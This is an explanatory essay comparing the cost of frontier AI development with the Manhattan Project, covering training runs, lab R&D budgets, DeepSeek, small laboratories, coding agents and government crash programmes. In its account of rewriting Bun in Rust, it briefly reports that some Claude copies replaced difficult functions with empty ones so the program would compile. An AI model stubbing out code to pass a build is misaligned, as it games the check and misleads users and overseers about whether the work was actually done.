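The final training run of a leading model probably costs between a few hundred million and a few billion dollars, at most about a tenth of what the Manhattan Project cost in today's money. The programme behind that run costs far more. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, which, after adjusting for inflation, is more than the Manhattan Project spent in its most expensive year. As a share of GDP, though, OpenAI's spending was less than a fifth of the project's peak. The AI industry as a whole spends more than the Manhattan Project did by both measures, but most of that money does not go on building the leading models.

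### The final training run

GPT-3's training run cost about $12 million in 2020. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated the training costs of 41 leading models to find out how quickly such costs were rising. Their preferred method spreads the purchase price of the chips over their working life, counts the share that covers the training run, and adds the cost of electricity. For example, if a chip costs $40,000 and lasts four years, a three-month run accounts for about $2,500 of its price. Their other method uses cloud rental prices.

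By the first method, the cost of a leading model has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, doubling about every nine months. Rental prices give almost the same rate. Excluding models trained on Google's TPUs, the cost has roughly tripled each year. Google did not sell TPUs at the time, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what they cost to make.

The choice of method matters more for individual models. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost about $40 million by the first method and $78 million at rental prices. Gemini Ultra, Google's leading model that year, cost about $30 million by the first method and $191 million at rental prices. Google paid only the production cost of its chips, while anyone renting them would also have paid Google's profit.

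Cottier and colleagues also estimated staff pay for a few of these models. Chips and other hardware made up 47% to 67% of the total cost, staff 29% to 49%, and energy 2% to 6%. In Goertzel's 2010 budget, most of the money went to salaries.

Epoch AI's estimate of $400 million for GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, also uses rental prices. That is about five times the cost of GPT-4 two years earlier, an increase close to the long-run trend. But costs do not rise with every model. Epoch AI concluded that the final training run for GPT-5, released later in 2025, used less computing than GPT-4.5's. Competition was one likely reason, since a larger run would have delayed the release.

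Companies rarely publish the cost of a single model, so outsiders have to estimate what the models of 2026 cost. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told investors that a training run can last weeks or months, cost many millions of dollars and still fail, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If the cost of the largest training run had kept growing 2.4-fold a year after GPT-4.5, it would have reached nearly $2 billion by November 2026. An estimate based on OpenAI's 2026 budget suggests a similar figure, but it depends on how much of a laboratory's computing goes into final training runs.

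### Most research computing goes on experiments

In 2024 OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion on computing for research and development, but only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificially generated training data, and models it never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares this estimate with figures from two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending on research computing when they went public.

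| Company | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Year to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | Year to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took total spending from the share prospectuses and estimated the cost of the final training runs themselves. They estimated how many FLOP each released model needed and converted this into dollars, assuming that the chips averaged 15% to 35% of full speed in the main stage of training and cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. Companies pay for research some months before a model appears, so Denain and Wu compared each year's spending with models released one quarter later.

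MiniMax's share is the least certain. About 40% of its estimated final-run spending went to one video generator, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without Hailuo 02, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to the other two. All three are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments use chips less efficiently, with jobs failing and machines sitting idle between them.

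The cost of the final training run can therefore fall while the whole programme gets more expensive. GPT-5 had a smaller final run than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it probably took more computing to develop, including experiments. OpenAI's spending on research computing was then on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

### What OpenAI spends in a year

OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public, but the journalist Ed Zitron obtained its accounts. Jacobs gives the main items in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. The last two rows of the table follow from OpenAI's revenue and operating loss.

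| Item | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $7.8 billion | $19.2 billion |
| Cost of revenue, mainly serving customers | $2.7 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Everything else | $0.9 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Total | $12.5 billion | $34.0 billion |

The 2025 total agrees with the Financial Times report that Stan (2026) describes in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. Research and development, the only part that counts as a cost of building models, made up 56% of the total. That spending covered more than one project, including Sora, a video generator that OpenAI shut down in 2026.

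Microsoft received $10.6 billion of the research money, presumably almost all of it for computing. The other $8.6 billion is an upper limit on what OpenAI spent on research staff, because it may also include computing from other suppliers. Pay has kept rising, and in the first quarter of 2026 OpenAI gave its employees stock worth more than $2.3 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. That is over twice what Los Alamos cost in today's money, though some of the stock went to employees outside research.

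In 2025 OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If it does the same in 2026, about $25 billion of its expected $50 billion in computing spending would go to research. If 9.6% of that goes to final training runs, as in 2024, OpenAI would spend $2.4 billion on the final runs of all its releases for the year. This is consistent with a cost of around $2 billion for the largest run.

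Adding the $25 billion to the research spending of the previous two years gives $52 billion for 2024 to 2026, not counting the cost of research staff in 2026. That is very probably more than the whole Manhattan Project cost, adjusted for inflation.

### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind spend

The AI company Anthropic spent $12.65 billion in 2025, including $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Anthropic published its finances in October 2026, before selling shares to the public.

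Anthropic uses one pool of computing for everything and does not disclose how it divides the cost. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates the split by subtracting from the total both the reported cost of serving customers and the most that free access to Claude could have cost.

| Computing and infrastructure | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
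|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Anthropic therefore used about two-thirds of its computing in early 2026 to build models or to run Claude for its own work. These two uses overlap a good deal, because Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

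Anthropic's total operating expenses then rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The company had run short of computing capacity and rented $5 billion worth at short notice, which it said costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Another $2 billion was a charge for matching employees' donations to charity, which is not a cost of building AI.

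Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Its research computing for the full year would come to about $19 billion if fourth-quarter spending matched the third quarter's and two-thirds of the year's computing spending went to research. Epoch AI estimated $4.1 billion for 2025, but it relied on press reports that put the company's total expenses about $3 billion below the figure in the prospectus, so the true increase may be somewhat smaller.

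Much larger figures in the same prospectus are poor measures of what it costs to build Claude. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but $94.3 billion of that was an accounting charge that grew because investors valued the company more highly. Anthropic has also committed to spending $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Only $70.7 billion of that is due in the year to September 2027, some payments run until 2045, and much of the computing capacity will serve customers.

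Anthropic has agreed to rent chips from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. A year at that rate would cost about $37 billion, more than the Manhattan Project after adjusting for inflation, though either side can cancel with 90 days' notice from early 2027.

Google DeepMind's spending is harder to estimate because its accounts leave out most of its computing. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 DeepMind had the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and OpenAI had about 1.7 million. OpenAI's computing cost roughly $17 billion that year, a third of its 2026 figure. At the same price per chip, DeepMind's would have cost about $15 billion, including the cost of serving users. Uncertainty about the number of chips alone means the figure could be anywhere from $10 billion to $24 billion. Google also probably pays less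 per chip because it designs its own. The British company's staff cost about £1 billion in 2024.

### How many people the laboratories employ

Anthropic's revenue over the 12 months to September 2026 was about $35 billion, or $6.6 million per employee, which implies a staff of roughly 5,300. DeepMind's British company would have had a little over 2,000 people in 2024 if each cost £470,000, as in 2019, and fewer if pay had risen.

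In one year, Anthropic's 5,300 employees do about as much work as all of Los Alamos did before Hiroshima, which was at most 5,000 person-years. Many of those employees sell or support products, so fewer than 5,300 build models. The Manhattan Project employed 125,310 people at its peak, nearly 24 times as many as Anthropic, but that figure includes construction workers and plant operators, whereas the people who make Anthropic's chips and build its data centres mostly work for other companies.

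### What the whole industry spends

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta reported roughly $400 billion of combined capital spending in 2025, and early in 2026 they planned to spend about $650 billion that year. Most of the increase since 2023 has gone on data centres and chips for AI, although the totals also include Amazon's warehouses and computers for ordinary business.

In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, with an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers. That is about one-sixth of New York City's average electricity use, which Berg and Ho put at 5.7 gigawatts. OpenAI's entire computing fleet used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and held the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. At the same ratio of chips to power, Colossus 2 would hold the equivalent of nearly 900,000. At $45,000 for each chip and its share of the building,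 the site would have cost about $39 billion, more than the Manhattan Project after adjusting for inflation. The real cost is probably lower, because newer chips do more work per dollar than the H100.

These industry totals greatly overstate what it costs to build any one AI system. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI together used between about a third and a half. Other companies used the rest, for purposes such as choosing advertisements. The five laboratories also repeat much of one another's work, and each uses a large part of its computing to serve customers.

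Adding the laboratories' bills to the cloud companies' capital spending would also be a mistake, because it would count some costs twice. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware. When Anthropic pays Amazon for computing, it is paying to use chips that Amazon has already counted as capital spending.

A better industry figure would cover only the computing that the leading developers use for research. At OpenAI's price per chip, the five laboratories' computing would have cost about $59 billion in 2025. If half of that was for research, as at OpenAI, research computing cost about $29 billion. This is probably too high, because the same method gives $11 billion for Anthropic's computing, while the prospectus gives $7.3 billion. If all five tripled their spending in 2026, as OpenAI planned to, research computing would have cost nearly $90 billion that year.

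### Compared with the Manhattan Project

The table compares yearly spending with the Manhattan Project's peak year, and everything else with the whole project. The peak year cost about $14 billion in today's prices, or $122 billion when scaled to the same share of today's GDP. The whole project cost about $30 billion in today's prices, or $285 billion when scaled to GDP.

| AI spending | Amount | Compared with | By prices | By share of GDP |
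|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run of GPT-4.5 | $0.4 billion | Whole project | 1% | 0.1% |
| Largest final run of 2026 (rough estimate) | $2 billion | Whole project | 7% | 0.7% |
| OpenAI's research and development, 2025 | $19 billion | Peak year | 1.4 times | 16% |
| Anthropic's research computing, 2026 (estimate) | $19 billion | Peak year | 1.4 times | 16% |
| OpenAI's research, 2024 to 2026 (partly estimated) | $52 billion | Whole project | 1.7 times | 18% |
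| Research computing of five laboratories, 2026 (rough estimate) | $90 billion | Peak year | 6 times | 74% |
| Capital spending of four cloud companies, 2025 | $400 billion | Peak year | 29 times | 3.3 times |
| Capital spending of the same four, 2026 (planned) | $650 billion | Peak year | 46 times | 5.3 times |

No final training run comes close to the cost of the Manhattan Project by either measure, but this compares the cost of a single run with the cost of a whole programme.

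Programme costs are the closest match to the cost of the Manhattan Project. OpenAI and Anthropic each now spend more on research in a year, adjusted for inflation, than the Manhattan Project did in its peak year, but as a share of the economy, each company's spending is about one-sixth as large.

The five laboratories' combined spending on computing for research is a smaller share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project's spending was at its peak, but adding staff pay could close much of the gap. OpenAI spent up to $8.6 billion in 2025 on research costs other than its payments to Microsoft, and its rivals have to offer similar salaries. The five together may therefore be spending about as large a share of GDP on building AI as the government spent on the bomb in 1944, though their spending is split among several competing projects.

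The cloud companies' capital spending is several times the cost of the Manhattan Project by either measure. It shows how much the industry is willing to invest in AI, including the business of selling it, but it doesn't measure the cost of building a human-level AI.

### Machines and people

The Manhattan Project spent 73% of its money on plant, while AI companies spend more on computing than on anything else. Computing for all purposes made up 58% of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025. According to figures Epoch AI took from their prospectuses, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai spent 57% and 62% on computing in parts of the same year, and 15% and 23% on staff. The three companies differ greatly in size, so the similar shares suggest that current methods of building AI require a company to spend a large share of its budget on computing, even if that budget is small.

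The amount of machinery per worker has grown much more than one would expect from the shares. In its peak year, the Manhattan Project's total spending, including salaries, was about $110,000 per worker in today's money. Anthropic spent about $3.5 million per employee on computing alone in the first nine months of 2026.

The machines in an AI laboratory also do a different job from those at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced material for a bomb that scientists were designing elsewhere. Research took only about 9% of the Manhattan Project's budget. In an AI laboratory, most of the research consists of running experiments on the machines. Physicists at Los Alamos could make progress with a blackboard while the factories were still under construction, but AI researchers have to pay for a large run to find out whether an idea works at large scale.

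AI companies have a financial advantage over the Manhattan Project because they can rent out their data centres. Hanford's reactors were useful for little besides making plutonium, but a data centre built to train one company's model can run another company's. SpaceX already rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. An AI company whose models disappoint can therefore recover part of its investment, as long as it finds customers before its chips become obsolete.

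## Can a small laboratory still build a leading system?

A laboratory of about 150 people can come close to the leading models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in December 2024. Its DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as the best general models from OpenAI and Anthropic at the time, and the final training run cost $5.6 million, less than half as much as GPT-3's. But DeepSeek had access to chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and it followed companies that had already paid to find out what works. None of the strongest models of December 2026 comes from a small laboratory. AI agents now let a few people do programming that used to take a team, but they have done much less to reduce the cost of computing.

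### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates the figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules. The first stage of training, in which the model learned to predict text, took less than two months and used about 96% of the chip time.

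The run was cheap partly because of the model's design. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model with many specialised parts that uses only a few of them at a time. It contains 671 billion learned numbers but uses only 37 billion to process each token (a word or piece of a word), and the cost of training depends mainly on the smaller number. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic at lower precision, which is faster.

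Some people suspected that DeepSeek had understated the chip time. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* checked the figure by multiplying 6 FLOP by the model's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which gives about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. It concluded that the reported chip time was, if anything, high for a model of this kind. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used scaling laws to estimate 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported total.

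The $5.6 million is credible as the cost of V3's final training run. DeepSeek wrote that it excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. It also excludes salaries, the price of the chips, and the cost of developing R1, another DeepSeek model whose outputs helped teach V3 to reason. At $45,000 for each chip and its share of a data centre, the 2,048 chips would have cost about $92 million.

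The report's appendix names about 200 contributors, roughly 150 of them in research and engineering. The others labelled data or worked on business and compliance. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put DeepSeek's staff at about 150 and reported that the company allegedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million. They also estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips, which it shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created and financed it.

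The table adds two rough calculations. The first assumes V3's final run used 9.6% to 22.6% of the research computing behind it, the range Denain and Wu found at OpenAI and two Chinese companies. The second uses Goertzel's figure of $130,000 per person.

| What the cost includes | Cost |
|---|---|
| V3's final training run | $5.6 million |
| Research computing behind V3 (rough calculation) | $25 million to $58 million |
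| One year's pay for 150 people (rough calculation) | $20 million |
| All the servers, including High-Flyer's use | $1.6 billion |
| Operating those servers | $944 million |

The two largest figures overstate the cost of V3, because the same machines were also used to trade shares, serve customers and train other models. Both figures are also outsiders' estimates. Patel and colleagues were most confident of a less precise claim, that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

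The two rough calculations add up to between $45 million and $80 million, less than the $100 million that Goertzel called ample in 2008. This is the best evidence so far for the small-team view. A laboratory that could rent its chips, hire people as good as DeepSeek's at modest salaries and avoid expensive mistakes might have built V3 for about that much. But V3 was not a human-level AI, and its builders already knew what kind of model to build.

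### Why it costs less to follow

A laboratory that comes second can read about methods that someone else paid to develop. DeepSeek's V3, for example, uses multi-head latent attention, which greatly reduces the memory a model needs while answering. Patel and colleagues report that the method took a DeepSeek team several months and a good deal of computing to develop. Once DeepSeek had published it, anyone could use it, and Patel and colleagues expected American laboratories to copy such improvements almost immediately.

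Followers also know which results are possible. OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 achieved comparable results about four months later. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek caught up quickly because the method was new and easy gains were still available. They expected catching up to take longer as developers spent more on the method.

A follower can also train its model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to teach smaller models to reason like R1. Patel and colleagues believe that some of DeepSeek's own training data came from OpenAI's models, against OpenAI's terms of service. Distillation saves the follower much of the work of finding out how to produce good answers, but it needs an existing model to learn from, so it cannot make the first human-level AI cheap.

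Prices also fall over time, even for a laboratory that copies nobody directly. Genewein and colleagues' figures imply a 4.5-fold fall each year, which includes a threefold saving from better methods. Patel and colleagues cite a fourfold yearly saving from better methods. They also cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that it could be tenfold. The table applies each rate, together with cheaper computing, to GPT-4.5's $400 million training run.

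| Yearly saving from better methods | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $89 million | $20 million | $4.4 million |
| 4-fold | $67 million | $11 million | $1.9 million |
| 10-fold | $27 million | $1.8 million | $120,000 |

The best public record of such savings is the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance on eight H100s. The time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to about three minutes in January 2025. The chips stayed the same, so the whole gain came from better methods and code. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes how a single training method, Muon, cut the time by 21%. A 15-fold improvement in eight months is much faster than any rate in the table. But the model is tiny and the contestants could try hundreds of adjustments cheaply, so large models probably improve more slowly.

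Comparisons between two large models are harder to interpret. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as V3, and performed no better. Meta released it only five months before V3. At 4.5-fold a year, five months of progress would save less than half the chip-hours, so most of the gap must come from the two companies' design choices. For example, Llama used all of its 405 billion learned numbers for every token.

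Public and non-profit groups can now afford final runs of this size. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, puts the cost of training Olmo 3.1 at about $2.75 million. The model has 32 billion learned numbers and comes from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The developers' own paper, *Olmo 3* (2025), reports elapsed time instead, because a dollar figure for the main stage leaves out work such as testing several settings for later training. One of those tests ran four settings at once for 36 hours, each on 256 chips, which would cost about $74,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

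A follower's savings may not bring it level with the leaders, because the leaders keep raising their budgets. If spending on the largest run grows 2.4-fold a year and each dollar achieves 4.5 times as much as it did the year before, the leaders' effective computing grows about 11-fold a year. A laboratory with equally good methods that always spends a tenth as much on its final run would be about a year behind. If its budget stayed fixed, it would fall another four or five months behind every year.

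DeepSeek has done better than that. It said in April 2026 that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). On the same assumptions, a lag that short would require a final run costing about 30% to 55% as much as the leaders', unless DeepSeek had better methods or saved money through distillation.

The falling price also makes the old small-team estimates more plausible. If Brockman is right that the leading models of 2026 are human-level, and the year's largest training run cost about $2 billion, then repeating it in 2029 would cost roughly $22 million. Goertzel's $25 million would cover that run, but not the experiments leading up to it. A small team could then build a human-level AI for about what he estimated, some years after a large company had done it first.

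### Small teams with billions of dollars

Several laboratories founded since 2022 have kept their staff small, hoping to find something the large companies have missed. The headcounts in the table are from early in each company's life.

| Laboratory | People | Money raised | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen Technologies | A handful | $20 million (2022) | A robot that learned to play Atari games with a camera and a real joystick (2025) |
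| Safe Superintelligence | 10 (September 2024) | $3 billion by April 2025 | No model released by the end of 2025 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | About 30 (February 2025) | $2 billion (July 2025) | A service for adapting other developers' models, and later models of its own |
| Reflection AI | About 60 (October 2025) | $2 billion (October 2025) | Nvidia was buying the company in October 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #190* |

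Among these small laboratories, only Keen has a budget like those of the 2000s. Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI. By that September it had raised $1 billion, or $100 million for each of its ten employees. Goertzel's 2010 budget allowed about $760,000 for each of his 33 people over the whole project. The small laboratories spend less on management and meetings, as Brooks would have advised, but they still expect to spend heavily on computing.

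Sutskever made the best case for such a company in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that Safe Superintelligence had more computing power for research than it seemed to, because larger companies use much of theirs to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects. He also said that researchers can show an idea works without the largest possible cluster, and noted that the first transformer experiments used no more than 64 chips. He thought everyone now had plenty of hardware and too few ideas, though in 2017 he had written that ideas would come from having more hardware.

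Ilya Sutskever may be right that his company, Safe Superintelligence, can find a new idea, but it would still have to show that the idea works at large scale. OpenAI is likely to spend about $25 billion on research computing in 2026, more than eight times what Safe Superintelligence had raised in total by April 2025. A small laboratory also suffers more when people leave. Safe Superintelligence lost one of its three founders to Meta in 2025, and several founders of Thinking Machines went back to OpenAI in January 2026.

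### Agents as a substitute for programmers

AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can now do much of a laboratory's programming. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives one of the most detailed accounts of such work. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. In May 2026 he used a pre-release Claude model to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code into Rust in 11 days.

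At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a piece of code, at least two others checked the translation for mistakes, and another corrected them. Sumner watched the process and changed the instructions when something went wrong. Early on, for instance, the copies kept undoing one another's work, and later some replaced difficult functions with empty ones so the program would compile. The translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed.

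The AI cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks the job would otherwise have taken three engineers a year. That would have cost $390,000 at Goertzel's rate, so the saving in time was much greater than the saving in money. At Bun's price of about 31 cents a line, the million-line program that Kurzweil inferred from the genome would cost roughly $310,000, compared with $104 million at Turing's speed.

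That comparison makes the agents look more capable than they are, because they had a working program to copy and more than a million automatic checks of whether the copy behaved correctly. Nobody has either for a human-level AI. The same caution applies to GitHub, which rewrote the software behind its Copilot programming assistant in the same language, Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that rewriting 800,000 lines was not affordable before agents. Jovanović (2026), in a sceptical review titled *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that headlines credited the work to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. The work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 separate batches of changes, with people reviewing the code, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026).

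Agents are less reliable at the varied work of an AI laboratory. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the software that serves models to users. OpenAI's researchers still value them highly. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing to keep their agents for three months.

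According to those answers, a team of 60 with agents is about as productive as a team of 100 without them. But the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days, more than four times what Goertzel budgeted per person. If his team of 33 used agents at that rate, the agents would cost about $20 million a year, four times his yearly budget.

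### Can agents find the missing ideas?

A small laboratory needs good ideas more than it needs code, and the evidence on whether AI models can supply those ideas is mixed. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments. On eight open-ended problems in AI research, a model decided what to try and drew conclusions from the results, while a separate agent wrote the code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less computing to match the best human expert on each problem, though the true figure could be from 1.15 to 4.4. It also cost about one-thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts.

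This advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The models' final scores still double only every 14.6 months, as they did before, which suggests that the models are reaching good results sooner without getting much further. Each attempt could use at most 40 hours on one H100, or about $80 of computing, so the test does not show how well the models would choose experiments that cost millions.

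Models do best on tasks where success can be measured with a number. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, spent months tuning the training of a small model by hand, and that an agent then took a single night to find improvements he had missed. He doubts that this ability will carry over smoothly to work that is harder to measure.

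Open-ended research is harder for AI agents. Researchers from Princeton, Stanford and other institutions gave agents up to six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents ran hundreds of experiments without help, but the original authors scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents kept pursuing unpromising directions and spent less than half of their budget. Two papers are a small sample, and AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* calls the results early evidence.

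Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, used a much larger sample. They gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with research published in 2026. The models picked similar broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. A proposal could be good even if nobody published anything like it, so the comparison measures resemblance to human researchers more than quality. Still, OpenAI staff said people had come up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary of the company's report. One of them, however, credited an agent with important suggestions.

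### Cheaper programming is not cheaper computing

A leading model would still be expensive to build if AI agents did the programming for free. MiniMax and Z.ai spent only 15% and 23% of their money on staff, so replacing every employee with these agents would save each company less than a quarter of its budget.

Agents could save more by reducing the amount of computing needed. If a laboratory uses 90% of its research computing for experiments, as OpenAI did in 2024, and agents made all of them 2.3 times as efficient, its research computing bill would fall by about half. Agents can also make the chips' software faster. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that beat the best human version of one AlphaFold calculation by more than 15%. Speeding up one calculation shortens a whole training run by much less, and nobody has shown that TasteVal's result holds for large experiments.

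Large laboratories get these savings too, often first, because their researchers have models the public cannot use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR investigated Anthropic's research and found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI doing research probably accounted for most of the speedup. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted in February 2026 that agents would expand each leading laboratory's effective workforce from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then hundreds of thousands. Agents run on the same kinds of chips as experiments, so a company with ten times as much computing power can also run about ten times as many agents.

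## Would a government programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project get there sooner?

A government could probably bring a very large training run forward by about two years, but it would bring human-level AI forward by less. Most of the gain would come from pooling chips that companies already own or plan to buy. No government has announced such a project. President Trump's Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project, aims to speed up science with AI, and its budget is far smaller than OpenAI's.

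### When money buys speed

Levin and Maas use the term "surface area" for how far a problem divides into parts that people can work on at the same time. A rich funder can pay for all the parts at once if they are separate and well defined, but hiring more people helps very little when each step has to wait for the one before.

For example, suppose a project would take ten years at its present budget, and ten times as much money would make part of the work go ten times faster.

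| Share of the work that money can speed up | Time with ten times the money |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1 years |
| 50% | 5.5 years |
| 90% | 1.9 years |

In 1932 physicists could not yet list the main parts of the job of building an atomic bomb, so even 40% of American GDP would probably not have produced one by 1935. By 1942 they could. The parts included separating uranium, working with unfamiliar metals and shaping explosives to squeeze plutonium evenly, and Groves could give each one to a different team.

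In 2020 Levin and Maas thought AI researchers were most likely still approaching the runway and needed more basic discoveries. But they took seriously the possibility that researchers were already on it and only had to make language models larger until one, whether "GPT-5 or GPT-12", reached human level. In that case a government could have overtaken OpenAI just by spending more. It was also possible that there would never be a runway, because a single idea that cost little to implement would suddenly make existing computers intelligent.

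They judged between these possibilities by looking at how well-informed people were spending their money. No AI laboratory received even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies had research budgets above $10 billion. If a laboratory could have made a convincing case that AGI was a few years of engineering away, one of those companies would presumably have funded the work. Hardly any leading researchers said they had a full plan for building AGI, and no government seemed to have started a crash programme.

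The companies now behave very differently. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, and its president says AGI has arrived. By Levin and Maas's reasoning, this is evidence that insiders think they are on the "runway", the stage at which an effort like the Manhattan Project could greatly shorten the time to AGI.

It is weaker evidence than it would have been in 2020, because companies now earn money from AI models long before the models reach human level. An investor who doubts that AGI is close can still fund a better programming assistant. Investors can also be wrong. Levin and Maas believe that DARPA misjudged the runway in the 1980s, and they expect other funders to make the same mistake. They argue that the possibility deserves attention even if nine out of ten crash programmes prove premature. That may be true, but ten programmes, each costing the same share of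 GDP as the Manhattan Project, would cost nearly $3 trillion in total.

Levin and Maas also proposed five more direct signs of a runway. The evidence in the right-hand column is from later years.

| Sign of a runway | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A list of separate problems that would add up to AGI | Weak. Researchers can name gaps, such as long-term memory, but do not agree on a full list. |
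| A known relation between resources and results | Partial. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but not what loss corresponds to human-level intelligence. |
| Progress that depends more on equipment than on rare talent | Strong. Computing is the largest cost at every laboratory with published accounts. |
| Several ways around each obstacle | Fairly strong. Developers can use larger models, more reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. |
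| Quick results from each attempt | Mixed. Small experiments take hours or days, but the largest training runs take months. |

The evidence suggesting that money can buy progress is much stronger than it was in 2020. It does not show that money would be enough to reach human-level AI, because nobody has a complete list of what is missing.

Outspending existing projects has also become harder for governments. Levin and Maas loosely defined a Manhattan-scale effort as one with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, which they thought only a few rich countries could afford. In 2020, $80 billion a year reasonably fit that definition. OpenAI alone will probably spend about $25 billion on research computing in 2026, so a programme ten times as large would now cost $250 billion a year. As a share of GDP, that is twice the Manhattan Project's peak.

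### How AI differs from the bomb

People were calling for a Manhattan Project for AI well before the current boom. Martin and Halina report that Ron Brachman, a former head of DARPA's research on cognitive systems, said in 2018 that building an AI as competent as a three-year-old would probably take a Manhattan Project. Goertzel had asked for $25 million, less than a thousandth of what the Manhattan Project cost, to do much the same thing.

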